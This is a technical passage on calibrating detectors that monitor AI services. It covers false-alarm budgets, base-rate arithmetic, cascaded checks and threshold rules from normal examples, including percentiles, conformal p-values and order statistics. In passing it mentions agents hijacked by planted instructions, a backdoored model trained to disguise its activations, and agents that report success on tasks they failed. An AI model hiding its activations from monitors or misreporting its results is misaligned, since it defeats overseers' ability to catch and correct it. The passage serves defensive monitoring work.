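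They also suggest why a backdoor should stand out. Changing some weights damages normal performance at once, while changing others hardly affects it. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact has to rely mainly on the second group, so the weight changes that affect it mostly differ from those that affect trusted examples. On the backdoor triggered by software engineers, the method had an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC was 1.000 on the model trained to disguise its activations.

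Each score requires many model runs and gradient calculations, so the method takes far more compute than reading an activation. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation monitor with a low threshold first and applying attribution only to the cases it flags. The model must also handle the trusted examples by normal means. This is harder to confirm than a correct output, but performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the examples contained the backdoor trigger. The scores also vary by chance because they depend on which altered models the software randomly draws. A normal case near the threshold may raise an alarm on one run and not on the next, so the operator should use the same altered models for calibration and deployment, or use enough of them that the difference is small.

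## Choosing a false-alarm budget when real problems are rare

On a busy service where real problems are rare, a detector that mistakenly flags 1% of normal requests can raise a hundred false alarms for every real problem, and someone has to sort through them. The operator therefore needs to consider the base rate of real problems and the reviewers' time before calculating a threshold.

### How rarity lowers precision

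Let *N* be the number of cases and π the base rate. The detector raises π × TPR × *N* true alarms and (1 − π) × FPR × *N* false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and *N* cancels:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are real problems, and its detector has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 60 of the problems and raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 normal requests. Its precision is 60/10,059, or about 0.6%, so reviewers have to check about 168 alarms for each real problem they find.

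For half the alarms to be real at the same TPR, there can be only 60 false alarms a day, which means an FPR of about 0.006%. For any target precision *P*, the required rate is

FPR = TPR × [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − *P*)/*P*]

A target of 10% would allow 540 false alarms a day, or an FPR of 0.054%.

Raising the threshold also lowers the TPR. For the jailbreak detector MTK, cutting the FPR from 5% to 0.1% lowered the TPR on one kind of attack from 93% to 19%. With 100 such attacks among a million requests, this fiftyfold cut would raise the precision only about tenfold, from 0.2% to 1.9%.

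The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The ratio of true to false alarms equals the ratio of problems to normal cases multiplied by TPR/FPR. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses this to compare tools that look for made-up citations in scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 90.6% of the made-up citations and 15.4% of the genuine ones. Its precision would be 2.9% if one citation in 200 were made up, and 71.6% if 30% were. The base rate changes every tool's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which tool has the highest precision. A tool with a lower FPR can still have lower precision if it catches too few problems. A simple lookup of each citation's identifier had an FPR of 4.3% but caught 21.8% of the made-up citations, so at a base rate of 2% its precision was 9.4%, against 10.7% for Opus.

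### A detector with a good AUROC and mostly false alarms

Researchers usually test detectors on data with a far higher share of problems than real traffic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases in each test set.

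To see what happens when attacks are rare, Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. One was a logistic regression that used counts of the tools the agent called and ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls. Because it learns from labels and uses tool traces rather than activations, its accuracy does not show how well a label-free activation score would do, but the arithmetic of rare attacks is the same for both.

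Abbasi and colleagues set their detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. On the test data, the detector had an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77.1% of the attacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the others. The researchers then calculated its precision for lower attack rates. If 2% of sessions were attacked, the detector would raise 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 would be real, for a precision of 0.076. If 0.1% were attacked, the precision would fall to 0.004.

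The precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. About 27% of them were "hard negatives", harmless cases that are easy to mistake for attacks. The detector flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, the precision was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all were hard negatives. An FPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless sessions it was measured on. For example, a cyberattack detector would probably raise more false alarms on a service popular with security professionals than on one used mainly for recipes and homework.

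Another detector in the study, which read the full text of each session, raised no false alarms on the 825 harmless test sessions. That result is consistent with a true FPR of up to 0.4%. Precision could then be as low as 0.77 with attacks in 2% of sessions, and below 0.02 with one attack in 10,000 sessions. The operator needs many more normal examples to verify a budget as tight as 0.006%.

### From reviewers' time to a budget

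An operator who doesn't know the base rate can start from the number of alarms that people can check. Suppose five reviewers can check 40 alarms each, or 200 a day. On a service with a million requests a day, the detector can then flag 0.02% of them. If 60 of those alarms are real, the other 140 can be false, so the false-alarm budget α is 0.014%. An operator who can't estimate the number of real alarms can start with a budget of 0.02% and lower it if the reviewers fall behind.

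The operator should also budget for fewer false alarms than it can handle in a day. A budget that averages 200 false alarms a day will produce more than 200 on about half of all days. If false alarms were independent, the daily number would have a standard deviation of about 14, so a budget averaging 170 would stay under 200 on most days. But in practice false alarms tend to come in bursts, because a news story or a new product feature can bring thousands of similar unfamiliar requests at once.

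Another approach is to review a fixed share of cases, starting with the highest scores. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) evaluates detectors of agents that report success on a task they have failed. When the detector flagged the top 5% of cases, it caught 51% of these false successes. When it flagged the top 10%, it caught 72% and half its alarms were real, which implies that about 7% of all cases were false successes. If only one case in 1,000 were a false success, a detector with the same true-positive and false-positive rates would produce alarms of which only about 1.3% were real.

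Reviewing a fixed share of cases keeps the workload steady, but reviewers get as many alarms on a day without problems as on a day with hundreds. The operator also has to collect a batch of cases before ranking them. With a fixed threshold, alarms can go out immediately and become more frequent during an attack, but the workload is unpredictable.

The false-alarm budget should be much tighter if an alarm blocks the user instead of going to a reviewer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for stopping jailbreaks that seek help with weapons of mass destruction. An earlier version refused 0.38% of real traffic. They say its refusal rate and computing requirements limited its usefulness in deployment. The new version refused 0.05%, which reduces refusals per million requests from 3,800 to 500.

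### Several checks on the same task

All these rates depend on the alarm unit. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates what happens when a monitor checks the same harmless task several times. If each of *n* independent checks has a false-alarm rate *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, this gives:

| Checks per task | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
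|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Checks on one task are rarely independent, because they often read much of the same text. Whatever the dependence between them, the rate per task, *R*, has these limits:

*p* ≤ *R* ≤ min(1, *np*)

For ten checks with a 5% false-alarm rate each, *R* ranges from 5%, if the same tasks set off every check, to 50%, if no task sets off more than one. An operator who wants false alarms on at most 5% of tasks could therefore allow each check 0.5%, which keeps *R* within 5% however the alarms overlap. But if the same tasks set off every check, *R* will be only 0.5%, and the detector will miss problems that looser thresholds would have caught within the budget.

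A score can work well on single attempts and still fail on whole cases, which are what matter to the operator. Gao tested activation probes on an agent that read a planted instruction and then made ten attempts at each case. One probe predicted which attempts would carry out the instruction with an AUROC of 0.922. Gao then set a threshold so that safe attempts would raise an alarm in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao chose ten attempts as a stress test, and an agent that makes only one attempt per case would need its own calibration.

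The base rate also depends on the unit being counted. If the million requests come in 100,000 sessions, and all 100 problems fall in 20 of them, the base rate is one in 10,000 requests but one in 5,000 sessions. Kim and colleagues describe an audit of a major AI conference that found made-up citations in 53 of 4,841 papers. That per-paper count doesn't show what share of the citations were made up.

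### Calibrating on each session's maximum

Setting the threshold τ using each session's highest score avoids the problem of dependence between checks. A session raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds τ, so if 5% of harmless calibration sessions have a maximum above τ, 5% of them would raise a false alarm, however their token scores are related. The monitor can raise the alarm at the first token above τ, before the session ends, and still flag the same sessions.

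Alfano and colleagues used this approach for their cyber-misuse probe in November 2026, because "a single false flag can interrupt an otherwise benign session". Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give each chunk of the session the score of its highest-scoring token.
2. Subtract a reference level from it. Users' requests and the model's replies have different levels, because their harmless scores are distributed differently.
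3. Take the largest result as the score for the whole session.
4. Choose a cut-off that at most 5% of the 3,846 harmless validation sessions exceed, which allows 192 false alarms.

Suppose the reference levels are 2.0 for requests and 3.0 for replies, and a session has requests scoring 1.5 and 2.4 and a reply scoring 3.1. Subtracting the reference levels leaves −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the session score is the largest of these, 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.3, the session raises an alarm because of the request that scored 2.4, although the reply had a higher raw score.

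On the test data, 5.44% of harmless sessions raised an alarm, and the probe caught 94.1% of harmful ones. With a budget of 1%, those figures were 0.98% and 80.2%. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, precision would be 1.7% with the larger budget and 7.6% with the smaller one. Most alarms would be false at either setting, even with this well-trained supervised probe.

The false-alarm rate also varies widely by source. With the 5% budget, the probe flagged 2.48% of harmless synthetic sessions and 6.93% of harmless sessions from deployment data. It flagged 19.3% of harmless sessions from Gray Swan, a vendor of red-teaming data, although that estimate has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. In a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, it flagged 0.56%. An operator whose users' sessions resemble those from one of these sources should expect that source's rate rather than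 the overall rate.

An alarm can flag a harmful session only after the harm has started. Of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, 279 raised their first alarm before the first harmful chunk, 1,586 during it and 795 after it. The other 168 raised no alarm. Some of the early alarms may have been right, since Alfano and colleagues reviewed the supposedly harmless chunks that the probe had flagged in harmful sessions and found that many appeared harmful.

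The maximum still tends to rise with length, so a threshold set on short prompts can raise more false alarms on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a linear probe that took the highest moving average of its token scores flagged 1.01% of ordinary short prompts but 13.55% of harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that took the mean over the whole prompt flagged 1.05% of the short prompts and 0.5% of the long harmless ones, but it missed 99.13% of the attacks hidden in long prompts because the harmless text diluted them. The moving-average probe missed only 1.73% of those attacks.

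A budget for the average false-positive rate (FPR) can put most of the false alarms on people with long sessions. If half of all sessions are short and have an FPR of 1%, and the other half are long and have an FPR of 9%, the overall FPR is 5%. Gao suggests limiting the FPR in the worst-affected group or giving each group its own budget. Either option requires enough normal examples from every group.

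### The cost-based rule and why it needs labels

An operator who could put a price on both kinds of mistake wouldn't need a false-alarm budget. Let *p* be the probability that a case is a problem, given its score. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. It pays to raise the alarm when the first amount is larger. By Bayes' rule, this happens when

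*L* > [(1 − π)/π] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Here *L* is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the score is among problems than among normal cases. The first bracket is the prior odds that a case is normal. With one problem in 10,000 requests, those odds are 9,999 to 1. If a false alarm costs $5 and a miss costs $5,000, the detector should raise an alarm when *L* is above about 10.

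With these costs, even a precision of 0.6% can be worthwhile. In the opening example, the 60 catches would save $300,000 a day and the 9,999 false alarms would cost about $50,000. But checking those false alarms at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours a day, so the operator might run out of reviewers long before the cost of false alarms exceeded the savings.

A threshold can be worthwhile without being the best one, so the operator has to look at what each further loosening adds. For MTK, raising the FPR from 0.1% to 1% adds 55 percentage points to the TPR, or about 61 per point of FPR. Raising it from 1% to 5% adds only 19 points, or fewer than 5 per point of FPR. These ratios are the average values of *L* for the newly flagged cases. If the rule requires an *L* of 10, the operator should loosen the budget to 1% but not all the way to 5%.

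The Gemini team used a version of this rule, choosing the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on labelled validation data, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. With these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if the TPR rises by more than ten times as much as the FPR. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, this would mean treating a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

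The harm from false alarms is easier to measure when the response to an alarm is automatic. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examines a setup in which a monitor flags suspicious reasoning steps and software inserts a tag expressing uncertainty. The tag can prompt the model to correct a mistake, but it can also disrupt sound reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the tag lowered accuracy on correct steps by 13.0 percentage points in one mode and 22.8 in another. The tags improved overall accuracy only when the monitor's precision exceeded 56.0% in the first mode and 58.9% in the second.

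You can't get *L* from a label-free score. You can use normal examples to estimate how common a score is among normal cases, but not among problems. Suppose 0.1% of normal requests score above some threshold. If 20% of problems do too, an alarm multiplies the odds of a problem by 200. If only 0.05% of problems do, an alarm halves the odds, even though the normal data are the same. The base rate is also hard to estimate without labels, because in the opening example a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain one problem on average.

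Operators without labels therefore set a false-alarm budget. Gao defines the aim as catching as many problems as possible while keeping the false positive rate at or below α. If higher scores mean a problem is more likely, the best threshold is the lowest one that stays within the budget. Operators can find this threshold using only normal examples, but they still won't know how many problems it catches.

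### A cheap alarm followed by a costlier check

A second check lets the first alarm have a much looser false-alarm budget. Suppose the detector in the opening example passes its 10,059 alarms to a slower language model, which confirms 90% of the real problems and wrongly confirms 1% of the normal requests. That leaves 54 true alarms and 100 false ones, so precision rises from 0.6% to 35%. The overall FPR is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, and the slower model reads only about 1% of the traffic.

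The slow model can't recover the 40 problems that the detector missed. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) similarly notes that when a language model checks a security scanner's findings, the pair can't find more flaws than the scanner does alone. To catch more problems, the operator has to loosen the detector's threshold. If an FPR of 5% raised the detector's TPR to 80%, the slow model would have to read about 50,000 requests a day and would pass on 72 true alarms and 500 false ones. The operator therefore needs two budgets, one based on the cost of running the slow model and one based on the reviewers' time.

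Multiplying the two FPRs is correct only if the detector and the slow model make independent mistakes. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, show that two independent checks multiply each other's likelihood ratios, and that the benefit disappears as their errors become correlated. In the example, the ratios are 60 and 90, which multiply to 5,400. Now suppose the slow model still wrongly flags about 1% of all normal requests, but these are increasingly the same ones that the detector flagged:

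| Share of the detector's false alarms that the slow model confirms | False alarms left | True alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 100 | 54 | 35% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 54 | 5.1% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 54 | 1.1% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 54 | 0.5% |

In the last row, the slow model removes no false alarms and loses six real problems, so the operator would do better without it. It is quite plausible that two checks would share some of their false alarms. For example, a tax question in Faroese may get an unusual activation score, and a language model trained on little Faroese may also misjudge it. Checks that read different things should share fewer false alarms.

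Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence for this. They found that scores from a linear probe on activations were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two text classifiers. But they measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts, so it is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms.

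Their figures from real traffic are more useful for setting a budget. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system refused 0.05% after combining both scores. On a million requests, that would be 55,000 checks and 500 refusals. Fewer than 1% of the probe's alarms led to a refusal, so the text classifier evidently didn't repeat most of the probe's false alarms. The system used about one-fortieth as much computation as an earlier design that ran a text classifier on all traffic.

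Kim and colleagues found a similar benefit in checking citations. Their rule-based tool settled 882 of 1,119 citations and passed the other 237 to a language model. Together, the tool and model caught 99.0% of the made-up citations with an FPR of 3.7%. In an earlier run, the same language model handled every citation, with the option of calling the tool. It also caught 99.0%, but its FPR was 43.1%. At a base rate of 2%, precision would be about 35% for the first setup and 4.5% for the second. Kim and colleagues treat the first setup's result as an upper bound because they developed the tool alongside the benchmark.

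The Gemini team's version uses two thresholds on one probe. Low scores pass, high scores raise an alarm at once, and those in between go to a language model. This combination had a lower error rate than the language model alone, while sending it less than 10% of cases. Scores above the upper threshold get no further check, so that threshold has to meet the final false-alarm budget by itself.

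## Computing a threshold from normal examples

After choosing a false-alarm budget α, an operator has to find a score threshold τ that keeps to it. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package for this task, a threshold's false-alarm rate is usually unclear until the system is running. The rules below calculate τ beforehand from *n* calibration scores. All assume that the calibration examples are normal and come from the same distribution as deployment traffic, so hidden anomalies among the examples or a change in the traffic would make any of them unreliable. Even when both assumptions hold, some rules miss the budget by a factor of ten or more.

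### Mean plus three standard deviations

The simplest rule takes two numbers from the calibration scores:

τ = mean + 3 × standard deviation

One rule sets the threshold τ three standard deviations above the mean score of the normal examples. If the scores follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 0.135% of normal cases lie above τ. The rule needs few examples. With 200 Gaussian scores, sampling error typically shifts the threshold by about 0.17 standard deviations, which puts the true false-alarm rate between about 0.08% and 0.23%. Two hundred scores are too few to estimate the same threshold from a percentile, because 0.135% of 200 is less than one example.

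But anomaly scores are often skewed. For example, scores might follow a standard log-normal distribution, which means that their natural logarithms are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their mean is then 1.65 and their standard deviation is 2.16, so τ is 8.13. The logarithm of 8.13 is 2.10, and 1.8% of a standard Gaussian lies above 2.10, so the rule gives about 18,000 false alarms per million normal requests instead of 1,350. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the error comes from assuming that the scores are Gaussian. Taking logarithms first would fix it, but the operator would need to know the distribution's shape already.

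Other score distributions cause the opposite error. If normal scores are spread evenly over a range, none is more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold at three standard deviations misses problems that score just above the normal range.

Whatever the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that at most 1/(1 + *k*²) of cases lie *k* or more standard deviations above the true mean. For three standard deviations, the limit is 10%. Guaranteeing 1% this way requires a threshold 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, which few real problems would exceed.

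Strong skew also appears in practice. When *DANTE* (2026), a system that looks for unusual signals in gravitational-wave data, scored 150,000 vetted normal segments, the distribution was lopsided and heavy-tailed. Its first version set the threshold at a percentile rather than a number of standard deviations. Rules based on standard deviations are still common in work on language models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports that an earlier backdoor detector, BadActs, relied on three-standard-deviation statistics for individual neurons.

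*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses a variant to find poisoned records in an AI agent's memory. It flags a record if its score is more than η standard deviations below the mean score of all the records, where the operator chooses η. Because the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the same records being tested, an extreme record increases the standard deviation and becomes harder to flag. With η at 3, the rule cannot flag anything in a memory of ten or fewer records, because no value in a set that small can be more than three standard deviations from the set's mean.

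### The chi-square cut-off

For the Mahalanobis distance *M*, the Gaussian assumption leads to a different formula. If activations with *d* entries are Gaussian, subtracting their mean and rescaling by their covariance leaves *d* independent standard Gaussian numbers. The squared distance is the sum of the squares of these numbers, and such a sum follows the chi-square distribution with *d* degrees of freedom. The rule is:

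raise an alarm if *M*² > χ²(*d*; 1 − α)

The right-hand side is the value that a chi-square variable exceeds with probability α. With two entries, the probability of exceeding *t* is e^(−*t*/2), so α = 0.01 gives a cut-off of −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21 for the squared distance, or 3.03 for the distance.

The formula fails for the same reason as the previous one, and in high dimensions a small departure from the assumption is enough to make it fail. With 4,096 entries, the average squared distance is 4,096 and the 1% cut-off is about 4,310, only 5% higher. If the activations of some harmless texts, such as legal documents, spread 3% more widely than average in every direction, their mean squared distance is about 4,345 and about 65% of them raise a false alarm.

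Estimating the mean and covariance causes a further error, even if the activations are exactly Gaussian. Suppose the operator estimates both from 200 examples with 32 entries each. The average squared distance of new normal cases is then 38.6 instead of 32, and a cut-off meant to flag 5% of them flags about 22%. There is an exact correction for Gaussian data, but it doesn't help with the skewed or clustered activations of real traffic.

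### The empirical percentile

A percentile threshold comes directly from the calibration scores. It assumes no particular distribution shape, so skewness and heavy tails don't invalidate it. The operator sorts the scores and sets τ so that a share α of them lie above it. With 2,000 scores and a 1% budget, τ is the 21st highest score, and 20 scores exceed it. But the rule fixes the false-positive rate only for the calibration sample, and *DANTE* warns that this alone doesn't establish the rate on new data.

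For the 200 Gaussian examples with 32 entries, calibrating on the reference data instead of separate data sets the threshold too low. The average squared distance is 31.8 for the 200 examples but 38.6 for new normal cases. The 95th percentile of the examples' squared distances is about 44.5, and about 26% of new normal cases exceed it, which is about five times the planned false alarm rate of 5%.

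Splitting the normal data avoids this. *K⁴* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a detector for computer logs, randomly divides its normal examples into two halves, builds neighbourhoods from one half and measures how well the other half fits into them. It then trains another model on these measurements to produce the final score, so an operator would need a third set of examples to calibrate the threshold.

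When normal examples are scarce, leaving out one at a time uses them more efficiently than setting some aside for the threshold. Min and colleagues had 200 clean examples for both building their score, which measures unusual jumps in activations between layers, and setting its threshold. They re-estimated the covariance of the layers' scores 200 times, leaving out a different example each time, and used the result to score the omitted example. They set the threshold τ at the 90th percentile of these scores.

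The target was a false-positive rate of 10%, but in tests on backdoored versions of four models the average rates were 12.5%, 14.8%, 15.2% and 15.7%. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation in a small sample, but chance should also push some rates below 10%, and all four averages are above it. Their procedure also may not remove all of the bias, because it re-estimates only the final covariance matrix. The means and standard deviations at each layer still come from all 200 examples, including the one being tested.

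### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods make a small correction to the percentile that turns it into a rule with a provable guarantee. The conformal p-value of a new case *x* is

*p*(*x*) = [1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *s*(*x*)] / (*n* + 1)

and the operator raises an alarm if *p*(*x*) ≤ α. If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 3/100. That is low enough for an alarm with a 5% budget but not with a 1% budget.

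The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the *n* + 1 scores is equally likely. A normal new case is therefore equally likely to take any rank, and it is among the top *k* with probability *k*/(*n* + 1). The probability of a false alarm is thus at most α. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks claims made by AI agents running an energy grid, adds that without ties this probability is at least α − 1/(*n* + 1), so it is close to α when *n* is large. The system calculates separate p-values for six classes of claim, which gives each class its own guarantee.

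The threshold τ is the *r*-th highest calibration score, where *r* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down, and only scores strictly above τ raise an alarm. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that follow a text token by token. From 4,999 reference runs, it records the highest value each run reached within 700 tokens. With α at 5%, *r* is 250, so 249 of the runs exceed the threshold. When *r* is 1, τ is the highest calibration score. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which detects hidden signals in generated text, sets its threshold this way from 512 examples, and a new normal case exceeds it with probability at most 1/513.

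The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. If many operators each collected their own *n* examples and calculated their own τ, their true false-positive rates would average at most α, but any one operator's rate could be well above or below that average. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes this variation as a Beta distribution with parameters *r* and *n* + 1 − *r* when scores have no ties.

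With 999 examples and a 1% budget, *r* is 10 and the distribution is Beta(10, 990). Its mean is 1% and its standard deviation is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1001) = 0.0031

or about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of operators would have a true rate above 1%, and about 7% would have one above 1.5%. On a service with a million normal requests a day, that last group would get more than 15,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. Their luck wouldn't even out over time, because they would use the same threshold every day.

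Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread of the true rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(α*n*). The spread is about 32% in this example, and reducing it to 10% takes about 10,000 examples for a 1% budget and 100,000 for a 0.1% budget.

Using the same calibration set for different cases also makes their p-values dependent, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new case looks more anomalous than it should. This dependence matters when an operator combines p-values, for example to test whether a day's traffic contains any anomaly. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining them, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues calculate that in large samples, with three times as many new cases as calibration examples, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%.

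Another standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, does remain valid under this dependence. It sorts the p-values of *m* cases from lowest to highest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most *q* × *i*/*m*, and flags the first *i* cases. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases is then at most *q*, again on average over calibration sets. An operator can therefore aim for a given precision without knowing the base rate.

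But the procedure needs a lot of normal data when problems are rare. Suppose the operator wants to flag 120 of a million requests and have half of them be real problems. The 120th-smallest p-value then has to be at most 0.5 × 120/1,000,000, or 0.006%. With *n* calibration examples, no p-value can be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so the operator needs at least 16,666 examples.

### The order-statistic rule

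An operator with a single calibration set may want assurance about the threshold computed from that set. The order-statistic rule lets the operator choose δ, the accepted chance that the threshold's true false-positive rate exceeds α. With δ at 5%, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most α.

To see how the rule works, give each calibration score a tail share, the proportion of all normal cases that score higher. If the scores have no ties, the tail shares are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The true false-positive rate of a threshold at the *r*-th highest score is that score's tail share, which is the *r*-th smallest of *n* uniform numbers. This quantity has the Beta(*r*, *n* − *r* + 1) distribution. It exceeds α exactly when fewer than *r* of the calibration scores fall in the top α of the normal distribution. The number that fall there is binomial, so

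P(FPR > α) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *r* − 1

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The operator uses the largest *r* that keeps this probability at or below δ.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) calls this an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces scores. In one of the paper's simulations, the plain percentile did not give a high probability of keeping the error rate below the limit. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the software starts from the highest score and works down through the ranks.

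The table compares the three rank-based rules for a 1% budget, with δ at 5% for the order-statistic rule.

| Calibration examples | Rule | Calibration scores above τ | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Percentile | 2 | 1.00% | 42% |
| 299 | Conformal | 2 | 1.00% | 42% |
| 299 | Order-statistic | 0 | 0.33% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Percentile | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
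| 1,000 | Conformal | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| 1,000 | Order-statistic | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |
| 10,000 | Percentile | 100 | 1.01% | 53% |
| 10,000 | Conformal | 99 | 1.00% | 49% |
| 10,000 | Order-statistic | 83 | 0.84% | 5% |

This confidence requires a higher threshold, which catches fewer problems. With 1,000 examples, the false-alarm rate averages only half of the 1% budget. With 10,000, much less of the budget goes unused.

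The formula also gives the smallest usable sample. The highest threshold the rule can choose is the highest calibration score, where *r* is 1. The true rate exceeds α only if none of the *n* scores falls in the top α, which happens with probability (1 − α)^*n*. Setting this to at most δ gives

*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if a threshold set at the highest normal score can't meet the requirement, no lower threshold can. The requirement therefore sets a minimum number of normal examples. At 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 for a false-alarm budget of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A busy service might need a budget of 0.006% for half its alarms to be real, which raises the minimum to nearly 50,000.

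These minimums apply to independent examples. Gao notes that exchangeability is enough for conformal p-values but not for this bound. If 5,000 calibration messages come from 50 users who each write about one subject, the effective sample size may be much closer to 50 than to 5,000. The operator can avoid the problem by taking one random message from each user, or by making the user the alarm unit.

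### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin

The order-statistic guarantee covers one threshold, at a rank that the operator fixes before seeing the scores. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every threshold at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of calibration scores above any threshold is within

ε = √[ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)]

of the true share. The operator can look at the scores, try several thresholds and still rely on the bound. It also remains valid when scores tie.

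With 200 examples and 95% confidence, ε is 9.6 percentage points. If 5% of the calibration scores lie above τ, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 14.6%. Even if none of the 200 scores exceeds τ, the upper bound on the rate is still 9.6%, whereas the order-statistic bound for the same threshold is 1.5%.

The margin is so wide because a single width has to cover the whole distribution, and estimates near the middle are much noisier than estimates in the far tail. Shrinking the margin ε to the size of the budget takes 738 examples for a budget of 5%, 18,445 for 1% and about 1.8 million for 0.1%. A budget ten times smaller therefore requires a hundred times as many examples, compared with about ten times as many under the order-statistic rule.

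Bates and colleagues offer a better adjustment for operators who want to compare thresholds freely. It is based on an inequality due to Simes and, like the DKW margin, holds for all thresholds at once, but it is much tighter in the tail. With 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, it raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046, while the DKW margin would raise it to about 0.04. It raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. The operator then compares the adjusted p-value with α as usual.

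### Extreme-value thresholds

The rank-based rules can't place a threshold above the highest calibration score, so an operator with 2,000 examples and a false-alarm budget of 0.01% would have to extrapolate. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record, gives a formula for this. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) lists both extreme value theory and the percentile as ways to turn scores into alarms without labels.

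The operator first chooses a preliminary cut-off *u*, high enough to isolate the tail but low enough to leave a fair number of scores above it. For many distributions, the excesses over a high *u* approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(*S* > *u* + *y*, given *S* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. The tail is heavy if ξ is positive and exponential if ξ is zero. If ξ is negative, the distribution ends at *u* − σ/ξ, and the fitted model assigns zero probability to normal scores above that point.

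Let *p*(*u*) be the share of calibration scores above *u*. Solving for the score that a share α of normal cases exceed gives the formula that Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, use to monitor satellites:

τ = *u* + (σ/ξ) × [(*p*(*u*)/α)^ξ − 1]

or *u* + σ ln(*p*(*u*)/α) when ξ is zero. They put *u* at the 98th percentile and set α to 1%, so they extrapolate very little.

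With enough data, the method works on the log-normal scores for which the three-standard-deviation rule failed. If we set *u* to their 95th percentile, 5.18, and choose σ and ξ to match the mean and variance of the excesses, then with unlimited data σ is 2.60 and ξ is 0.23. For a budget of 0.01%, these values give a τ of 41.1, compared with the correct value of 41.2.

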